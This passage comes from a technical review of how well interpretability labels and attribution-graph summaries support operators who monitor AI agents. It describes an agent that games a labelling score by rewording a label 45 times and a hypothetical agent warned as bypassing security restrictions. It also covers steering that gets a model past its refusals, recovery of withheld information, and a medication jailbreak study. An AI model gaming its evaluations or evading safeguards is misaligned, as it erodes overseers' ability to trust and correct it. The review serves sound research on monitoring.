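| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The paper's summary reports 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the gap, because 58% is the experts' detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores. The experts still came last on every measure and wrote the best label for only one of the 27 features.

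Some expert labels scored poorly despite being accurate, so the low scores don't show that the experts understood the features least. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which noted that the feature is also active on "thus far" and on the "to" of "to date", scored 59%. Another expert label correctly described a feature as anticipating a word related to applications and scored 55%, while a Delphi label that described only the triggers scored 85.5%. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that seems to have had trouble applying labels with qualifications. Haiku also wrote the agent's and Delphi's labels, so only the experts' labels had a different writer and judge.

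The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed output features but did not raise its detection or fuzzing score. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times to try to gain 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because no single sentence can describe some features. This has some support, since the best label averaged 91.6% when one token accounted for at least half of a feature's activity and 76.7% for the most diffuse features. But the experts' low scores are poor evidence for a ceiling, because a test that marks down correct detail would produce low scores even without one. For an operator, a high detection score shows little more than that a small model can use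 the label to sort typical passages.

### What labels leave out

**Weak activations.** The strongest examples of a feature often look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that more than 98% of activations are weaker and look much noisier. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured the difference without using labels. They showed people five passages, four of which activated the same feature at similar strength, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time across 56 features and 78% with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Weak activations are harder to interpret, but they still carry meaning. In live work, a feature will usually be active at one of these lower strengths, where a label written from its top examples is least reliable.

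**A text can fit the label without activating the feature.** A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature responds to harmful requests in general. The dashboard can't confirm this, because it contains only texts on which the feature was active. EleutherAI had a language model write new texts from the labels, and for many labels, none of the texts activated the feature. The fault could lie with the label or with the feature.

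Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it is active. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested scored well. But of 1,347 features with excellent interpretability scores, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know each passage's source judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of the genuine examples the same way, so poor passages do not explain the failures.

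Eighty-two in 1,347 is about 6%, far below the "majority" of interpretable features that Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute to this work. Even that figure may be too favourable, because the method only works on features that are active fairly often and still respond to shortened passages, which excluded about four fifths of the sample. The excluded features are likely to include those for rare events, which an operator may care about most. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew larger.

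**Gaps in general features.** Absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over part of a general one, is a form of low sensitivity with a known cause. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A passage about algebra should activate both, but the training loss penalises each active feature. If the algebra feature's direction also includes what algebra shares with the rest of mathematics, the SAE can rebuild the activation from that feature alone, so training tends to switch the mathematics feature off for algebra. The explainer is shown passages on geometry and calculus, so it still labels the feature "mathematics". Random inactive passages are rarely about algebra, so detection is unlikely to reveal the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against reading an inactive feature as a sign that the model lacks the information.

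**One label for many features.** McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

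The figures overstate the problem for everyday use, because many of the labelled features concern the same few points of grammar, and features in different layers or models may deserve the same label. McCann expects different features to share machine-written labels at least as often, but did not test this. Short labels still lose detail. For example, the experts noted that some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra and others in scientific contexts, but a pipeline that keeps only the label discards those notes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) also reports difficulty telling thematically similar features apart in Llama 3.1.

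McCann proposes a score that would catch such collisions. The judge receives the label of one feature and two texts, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and chooses the text that fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% if both features respond to plural nouns. The proposal is untested and would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the judge as a single detection score.

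**Effects on the output.** Most labels describe only what activates a feature, not how it affects the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights to examine the two separately. Comparing the direction a feature reads with the model's input tokens shows which tokens tend to activate it. The direction it writes gives the promoted tokens that a dashboard lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly recognised input tokens, while features in late layers mostly predicted output tokens.

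To check the output side, Liu and Deng set a feature to zero and measured the change in the score of the token it was supposed to promote. They did the same with a feature of matching size whose promoted tokens had no common theme. The themed feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This confirms that the method finds real effects, but only for features tied to recognisable tokens. A feature can also change which earlier words the next layer attends to, which a list of tokens would not show.

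The same omission occurs in descriptions of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description covers what activates it but doesn't mention "John".

### Diagnosing failures with DECODE

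A low score doesn't reveal whether the explainer wrote a bad label or the feature had no clear meaning to describe. The remedies differ: a better prompt may fix a label, but an incoherent feature requires a new SAE. DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues built, helps researchers tell which is at fault. For each feature it shows 20 passages of varying strength and labels from three different language models, with three scores for each label. It also groups phrases on which the labels agree. Researchers then sort the features into five categories:

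- *Well-explained*: the labels capture what the passages share.
- *Missed syntax*: the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- *Missed context*: the labels omit a shared topic or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the passages have nothing coherent in common.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

Splitting can be harmless, as when a large SAE replaces one mathematics feature with separate features for geometry and statistics, each of which can have an accurate label. Incoherent splitting is more misleading. In the SAE that Kim and colleagues studied, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another was active only on "state". The second feature's label correctly referred to the word "state", but only a comparison of the two features showed that the first covered the whole prefix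 with that one arbitrary exception.

Three researchers experienced with SAEs used DECODE on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each spent about two hours and judged 138 to 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the remaining features. Across the three researchers, 45 to 51% of features were well-explained and 43 to 46% were noisy. These results suggest that poor labels are mostly due to the SAE.

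The exact shares are doubtful because they rest mainly on the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that a language model and one of the researchers had spent more time labelling. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across the five categories. The reference set itself reflects one person's reading of the categories.

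When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only thresholds on automatic scores, they recognised just 10% of the noisy features and misclassified 58% of them as well-explained. Across their sessions, the experts recognised 67 to 87% of the noisy features, but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the thresholds. If a label will support a warning, the experts' kind of error is safer, because it means discarding some good labels instead of trusting meaningless ones.

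Labels can mislead people too. One of the three experts usually read the labels before the passages. After reading the label "missing" for one feature, this expert looked for that pattern, found few matches and judged the label inadequate. The expert then looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, one of three such reversals. The other two experts studied the passages first and did not have this problem. An operator sees only the label, not the passages.

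### Whether the labelled unit is real

Labeling a feature assumes that the feature is stable, but SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different random start, or seed, can give a different dictionary from the same model and data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the features of two standard SAEs overlapped by as little as 30%. They argue that such low overlap is avoidable. They pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the directions match as closely as possible overall, then average the similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, where 1 would mean identical directions. The 30% figure comes from a different measure, so the two can't be compared directly.

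Better agreement between dictionaries would make labels reusable, and Song and colleagues found that dictionaries with higher agreement also had features with more similar explanations. But 0.80 is an average, so a particular feature may have no close counterpart after retraining. The error rate of a warning based on one SAE would have to be measured again for the next SAE.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a label is right, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study of SAEs for language models with randomised weights. In several settings, these SAEs had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. So a feature can have a readable label without reflecting anything the model has learned.

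Neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are part of the model and need no second network. Arora and colleagues had already shown that circuits of neurons can be as compact as circuits of SAE features. In October and November 2026, several researchers went further and argued that neurons are readable as they are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that many apparently mixed neurons grew outwards from one idea. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

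In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested descriptions that agents had written for neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge using these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong, describable activations. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

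The 95% accuracy doesn't establish that the descriptions are precise, because it was measured on random text, the same easy test that the broad "stop" label passed. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, and the two figures do come from different models.

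Another obstacle is that models use too many neurons for anyone supervising live work to read all their descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in error to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the strongest 320 neurons in each layer remained active for each token.

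Recent evidence makes neurons a serious alternative to SAE features, especially where a warning must carry over from one analysis to the next. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons, chosen partly by their descriptions, to detect harmful text. But neuron labels are no safer to rely on than SAE feature labels. Language models write and grade both in much the same way, and the "John" neuron shows that neuron labels can omit the same things.

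### What an operator could wrongly infer

Suppose the operator supervising the disk-space agent sees one line beside the request to delete "old_backups": "Active feature: bypassing security restrictions (score 0.9)".

If the label came from activating passages, it means only that the current text resembles passages about bypassing restrictions. The agent may be trying to bypass a restriction, or it may just have opened a security manual. The label also doesn't show that the feature influenced the proposed command. Testing that would require changing the feature's activity and checking whether the command changes.

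The 0.9 score measures how well a judge could predict the feature's activity from the label, usually on passages that were easy to tell apart. The operator could also mistake it for the probability that the warning is right, but the labelling procedure doesn't measure how often an agent is really bypassing a restriction when this feature is active.

The SAE could have split one concept into two features that both respond to the same sentence in the manual, so a second line reading "evading access controls" is not necessarily independent confirmation.

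An operator who sees no warning may wrongly assume that nothing is wrong. The relevant feature may have low sensitivity, or a narrower feature with an unfamiliar label may have absorbed the case. A harmful plan could also consist of parts that look innocent individually. Hindustan Times reports an example from Neel Nanda in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Both labels could be correct, and the operator would still have no reason to intervene.

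## Grouping features and summarising a graph

Labelling turns the Dallas graph into 42 short descriptions, which are still too many for an operator. The next steps are to merge features that do the same job into supernodes and to describe the grouped graph in words. At first, researchers grouped features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, using the directions in which they write or the edges between them, but no method gave all the groupings they needed. In 2026, several teams automated the grouping using other kinds of information.

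### What a supernode asserts

Ameisen and colleagues explain grouping with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit.

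Grouping features into a supernode is a claim that they play the same role in the computation being graphed, though they may mean different things elsewhere. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. It is in the group only because of what it contributes on that prompt.

The assertion can therefore be false even when every label is correct. For example, two features may respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions. Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Beyond that, they group features by similar contexts, effects on the output or edges, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. Two researchers with different hypotheses could reasonably group the same graph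 into different supernodes.

Three automated methods replace this judgement with a fixed procedure. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what causes their activity and how they affect the answer. Patel and colleagues ask a language model to sort features using written descriptions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to a few test prompts.

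| Method | Information used for grouping | Information ignored |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | The input tokens a feature depends on and the candidate answers it affects, over a set of related prompts | What the feature does in other text; its layer; how attention chose which tokens to read |
| Grouping by description | A description of each feature, the prompt, and the model's three likeliest next tokens | Layer, token position, and every edge in the graph |
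| Probe prompting | The tokens on which a feature peaks in the test prompts, and how widely its activity spreads | Edges between features; behaviour outside the test prompts |

### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG can work with any kind of feature, but Arora and colleagues ran it on the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and prompt it computes an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists. The first list has an entry for every input token *i*:

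Attr(i) = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

Here *m* is the neuron's activity and *x(i)* is the list of numbers that represents token *i*. The derivative measures how much the neuron's activity would change if the token's numbers changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual numbers gives an estimate of how much of the activity is due to that token. The second list has an entry for every candidate next token *j*, whose score is *y(j)*:

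Contrib(j) = m · ∂y(j)/∂m

This estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers that candidate's score. In an invented example, a neuron has an activity of 3, of which 2.4 might come from "Dallas" and 0.6 from "state". The neuron might then add 1.2 to the score of "Austin" and subtract 0.4 from the score of "Sacramento".

A dashboard gives much less of this information, because it describes a feature mainly by the words near its peak and the tokens it directly promotes. To test how well nearby text explains a neuron, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer, found the 20 passages that activated each one most, and measured how much of the activity came from the eight preceding tokens. This local context explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. They also looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to each next token. More than half of the time, that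 neuron was active on a token earlier than the one immediately before the next token. A label written from highlighted words and their neighbours can therefore miss both the cause of a neuron's activity and its effect.

ADAG then compares neurons in pairs. It measures the similarity of their input lists, *a*, and of their output lists, *b*, each on a scale from −1 to 1, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two with the harmonic mean:

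s = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons that respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (*b* = 0.1) have a harmonic mean of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposed, *s* is 0. ADAG averages *s* over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups.

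On a set of capital-city questions like the Dallas one, at most 0.1% of pairs of neurons within a group had wholly opposed effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for ordinary clustering methods. But many neurons would have fitted a neighbouring group almost as well. On a scale where 1 means that a neuron sits firmly in its own group and 0 means that it lies on the border with another, the average was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

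To describe a group, ADAG averages the profiles of its members and gives the averages to explainer models. One explainer describes the words that activate the group, and another describes its effects on candidate answers. Simulators then score the descriptions by correlation, as for single labels. Arora and colleagues compared the results with an expert's descriptions of eight groups that people had picked out for the Dallas prompt:

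| Group | Input: human | Input: model | Output: human | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language models matched the expert on inputs and did clearly better on outputs. But the comparison gave them an advantage, because they wrote 20 descriptions of each kind for every group and kept the highest-scoring one. The same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote and simulated the output descriptions. These figures show that a language model can write descriptions that a simulator can use, but they are weaker evidence that it interprets the groups better than the expert.

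Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses both descriptions into a label of one to three words. The simulators don't score these labels, which can be misleading. When Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, one group for the Dallas question was labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", though they describe it as a broad group for capitals. Switching it off cut the probability of "Austin" to 1%, while switching off almost any other group left the probability above 99%. An operator who saw only the label would probably dismiss the group as irrelevant to a question about Texas.

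### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest procedure that works. GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The same model then forms the groups in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups or to none.
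3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and a graph of about 585 features costs about $0.60.

The evaluation used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In *feature detection*, a judge reads a description of the group and picks the one feature description out of ten that belongs to it. In *text detection*, the judge picks the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

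| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, whole graph | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's large lead in feature detection is weak evidence that its grouping is better. The pipeline sorts features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether a judge can sort them using those descriptions. A person who groups two features because they feed the same later node would lose points. Text detection is closer to neutral, and people and the pipeline score about equally on it.

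The capital-city questions give better evidence. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 of them, 50 about US states and 50 about other countries, and checked whether the pipeline found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. It did for 97. Of the other three, two had the right features in the graph but the pipeline failed to group them, and one had no such features in its pruned graph. Suppressing the middle group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it, including on questions the model had initially got wrong. These effects make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini had simply guessed "Texas" from the prompt and predicted answer it had been given.

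The pipeline worked less well on raw neurons. On the same questions, it placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found no Vermont group among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. Alternatively, given ADAG's finding about nearby text, the descriptions may miss what the neurons do.

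Another weakness is that GPT-5 mini is instructed to produce a cohesive graph that brings out the prompt's main meaning, and to leave features for punctuation, grammar and formatting ungrouped in almost all cases. In the last phase, it also drops groups with no clear connection to the reasoning from prompt to answer, although it is supposed to keep competing answers. This makes the graphs easier to read. But if the model being explained had chosen its answer because of a formatting quirk, the features for that quirk would probably be discarded, and the operator would get an explanation that made the decision look more reasonable than it was.

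Cheap annotation makes it possible to search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them on criteria such as hidden intermediate steps, and reviewed the top 10 by hand, finding two of them interesting. Given "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", the model under study predicted "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text never mentions water. It continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had represented the river in advance. Annotation costs about five cents per graph, or around $50 for all 1,000. The experiment doesn't show how many interesting graphs the filter missed among the other 990.

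### Grouping by test prompts

A feature's peak on a single prompt can be misleading. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On other prompts it peaks on "the" and "as", and in each case "capital" comes shortly afterwards. The feature is therefore better described as "say capital" than as a detector for "is".

Their method, probe prompting, looks for such patterns systematically. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five test prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The system records where each feature peaks and how widely its activity spreads. Fixed rules then give the feature one of four roles:

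- It detects one particular word. At least 80% of its peaks must fall on the same token.
- It represents a concept, with peaks on several related words.
- It represents a relationship or context, with activity spread over much of the text.
- It promotes a word that is about to come, with peaks on function words such as "is" or "the".

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace every assignment to a rule and change it, which is an advantage over relying on a language model's judgement. The thresholds came from trial and error on pilot graphs, and Birardi and Paulo didn't measure how much the groups would change if the thresholds moved by 10 or 20%. The list of function words is specific to English and transferred poorly to French.

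On the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. Two scores describe how much of the graph these groups cover. The first, *completeness*, is also used for pruned graphs. Here it is the average share of a node's input that comes from grouped features, with more weight given to nodes that influence the answer more. For example, if "say Austin" has a weight of 0.6 and gets 80% of its input from grouped features, while "Texas" has a weight of 0.4 and gets 50%, completeness is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

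*Replacement* is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that stays within grouped features all the way. It tends to be lower because influence can leave the grouped features at every step. If 80% stays at each of three steps, about 51% reaches the answer without leaving.

| Dallas graph | Features grouped | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
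| Human annotation | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both scores depend on which features are grouped, but not on how they are divided among groups. Putting all 458 features into one group with an arbitrary label would still give scores of 0.83 and 0.53. Adding features also raises the scores, so the automatic grouping may score higher because it includes more of them. The human annotator reached a completeness of 0.70 with less than a twentieth as many features, which is arguably more useful to a reader with little time. The graph omits how the attention patterns were computed, so even a replacement score of 1 would leave that part of the computation unexplained.

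### Answering a question from the graph

All three methods end with a labelled diagram that somebody still has to read. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a person ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. A team of AI agents then looks for the answer by following edges through the attribution graph. The agents need no special training, but they get written instructions and suitable tools for each kind of task, such as a tool for steering features.

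In one test, the agents had to find spurious features used by probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. A feature is spurious if it only tends to accompany that property. For example, a probe for a person's profession might respond to "he" and "she". In another test, the agents had to recover information that the model had been fine-tuned to withhold, as in the game Taboo. In the third, they had to get past a model's refusals by steering it. On all three, Circuit Oracle did as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph.

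This is closer to what an operator needs because the answer can be about the decision at hand. An operator can start by asking "Is the agent treating this permission as an obstacle?", which is more useful than starting from a diagram of everything that influenced one token. But when Circuit Oracle only matches a simpler method on a task, the graph has added nothing for that task, and the benefit is that one system can handle several tasks.

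Asking a language model to look for spurious features also risks false positives. A graph with hundreds of features almost always contains something that looks spurious, and the model may well report it. Before relying on such answers, anyone using them would need to know how often the system reports a spurious feature when there is none.

### What pruning and merging remove

**Weak influences.** With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lost about 20% of the behaviour explained. The lost part is hard to recover because it is spread across many weak influences. In one analysis in *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), 625 edges carried 78% of the graph's total edge weight, but reaching 96% took 36,350 edges. A summary of a few sentences can cover only the strongest edges, so it works best for computations with a few strong steps. If a model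 reaches a decision through thousands of small influences, any short list of reasons will be unrepresentative.

The choice of threshold also affects which edges survive. Parekh pruned the same graphs in nine ways and compared the results in pairs. On average, two versions shared about a third of their combined edges, or about half of each version's edges if the two were the same size. Parekh chose the nine settings to prune different parts of the graph, so two ordinary settings would probably produce more similar graphs. Still, an explanation based on one pruned graph may depend on a threshold that nobody considered.

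Parekh's remedy is to keep only the edges that appear in every version. In a separate experiment on 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the nodes that such edges connect with their activity on a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. It moved 57% as far as when Parekh replaced the activity of every node from all the pruned versions in that experiment. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The prompts were short and factual and the models were small, but the check takes little compute and would suit any summary meant for an operator.

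In the acronym graph, "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly by influencing attention, which the graph can't show. Grouping features can't recover this missing influence, so a reader of the summary would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

Features can influence only later layers, so an attribution graph has no loops, but merging features can create them. Suppose an early Texas feature feeds a "capital" feature, which feeds a later Texas feature. If the two Texas features are merged, "Texas" points to "capital" and "capital" points back to "Texas", and anyone describing the link in a sentence has to pick one direction. Merging can also hide token position. If a prompt mentions two people and the "person" features at both places end up in one group, the summary no longer shows which of the two people the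 model was using.

**Competing paths.** When researchers merge features, they add up the edges between the groups:

A(S→T) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all *s* in group *S* and all *t* in group *T*

If one Texas feature adds 4 to "say Austin" and another subtracts 3, the merged edge is 1, which looks like a weak influence even though it combines two strong, opposing ones. ADAG largely avoids this by keeping neurons with opposite effects in separate groups. Grouping by description avoids it only if the descriptions happen to mention the opposition.

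A one-sentence summary can omit competing predictions that the diagram shows. In the second interesting Wikipedia graph, the prompt was about which Academy Award the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won. The model predicted "Animated", while separate groups promoted other award categories. "The model recognised an animated film" would be a natural summary, but it leaves out those other groups. In this case an operator could get much the same information from the model's next-token probabilities, without a graph.

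### Whether a readable group is a real one

Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to about 200 addition problems, a task for which earlier research had already established how models work. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one path computes the last digit of a sum while another estimates its size. The pipeline produced 1,885 groups. A language model sorted the groups' names and classed 65% as referring to surface tokens, such as a particular digit, and 29% as referring to saying a number. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, had names that referred to a step of arithmetic. On a sample of 20 graphs, the groups nevertheless scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. These scores show that the members of a group resemble one another, but in ways that may be unrelated to how the model finds the answer.

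Steering can reveal this kind of failure. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths handle the two digits, and a detection score could not have shown this effect.

Steering also tests labels. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers it would normally refuse. In this one, a hurried user who has lost track of some pills asks which to take. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups, switched off or doubled each group, and had a language model judge 50 replies each time. Without steering, 28% of replies contained harmful advice.

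| Group label | Harmful replies, group switched off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests. Switching it off removes a safeguard, and doubling it helps a little. The second group, labelled "safety refusal trigger", does the opposite of what its label suggests. Switching it off eliminated harmful advice, and doubling it more than doubled the share of harmful replies. Doubling it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 24%, so part of the effect may be general disruption. But across more than 150 variants of the prompt, the group also had more influence where the jailbreak succeeded more often, which again contradicts the label. An operator who saw that the "safety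 refusal trigger" was active would be wrongly reassured.

Many groups in a graph also have very little effect on the model's answer. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues switched off 25 groups one at a time. Only one changed the top answer, and 22 moved the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. Some of these had labels such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", and a summary should leave them out.

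But a small effect doesn't prove that a group is irrelevant. For 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single group left the answer at 42, although some of the groups must contribute to it. When several paths lead to the same answer and one is removed, the others can compensate. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) raises the related objection that removing components one at a time loses the causal dependencies between connected components.

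In the most demanding tests, researchers try to replace one answer with another. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the feature groups for one US state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. As a control, they steered the same number of random features from the same layers, and succeeded 0.7% of the time. Choosing the most influential features regardless of their labels succeeded only 4.2% of the time, so the labels contain information that influence alone does not.

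The method did less well elsewhere, succeeding on 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These are also best-case figures, since Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a good steering strength when the default failed. The random controls were given the same search, so the comparison is fair, but a single attempt chosen in advance would succeed less often.

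They also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones, using Texas as the target because only the Dallas graph had a human annotation. The automatic groups redirected the model to Austin from 40 of the 49 other states, and the human-made groups did so from 38. The groups for the starting states were automatic in both cases, so the comparison tests human grouping only for Texas.

In three of the four subject areas, steering random features as a control suppressed the original answer more than steering the labelled groups did, but did not produce the intended new answer. Because a model's answer is easy to damage, an experiment that only switches a group off and reports a drop in the right answer is weak evidence for the group's label unless it includes a matched random control. Redirecting the model to a particular alternative answer is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely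 to happen by accident.

Even a successful swap doesn't establish that the model normally computes the answer this way. Strong amplification can push activations beyond their usual range, and features that can force an answer may have had only a small part in producing the original one. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models through Scalable Attribution Graph Decomposition* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) describes another problem, which it calls validation circularity. If researchers use the same ablation experiments to find a circuit and to validate it, the validation is not independent.

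These tests are too slow for live decisions. Probe prompting alone takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, before any swaps. An operator would have to rely on earlier tests, and a supernode made for one prompt has none. ADAG partly avoids this problem because it forms its groups over a set of related prompts, and the same neurons can be checked again on a new prompt. Across the variants of the medication prompt, the influence of "pills safety redirect" correlated at −0.70 with the jailbreak's success rate. This correlation could be a first step towards an error rate for a warning, but it would have to hold on new prompts, because ADAG used these same prompts to form the group.

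## Reading activations directly as text

Labels and supernodes both describe activations in ordinary language indirectly, through intermediate units. Somebody has to find the features, describe them, group them and summarise the groups, and an error at any stage carries over to the next. A more direct approach is to train a language model to read an activation and write out what it contains.

Nobody knows the right description of a given activation, so there are no correct answers to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need them, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). One model turns the activation into text, and a second model tries to recover the activation from the text alone. If the second model succeeds, the text must have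 carried much of the activation's information.

### How an NLA works

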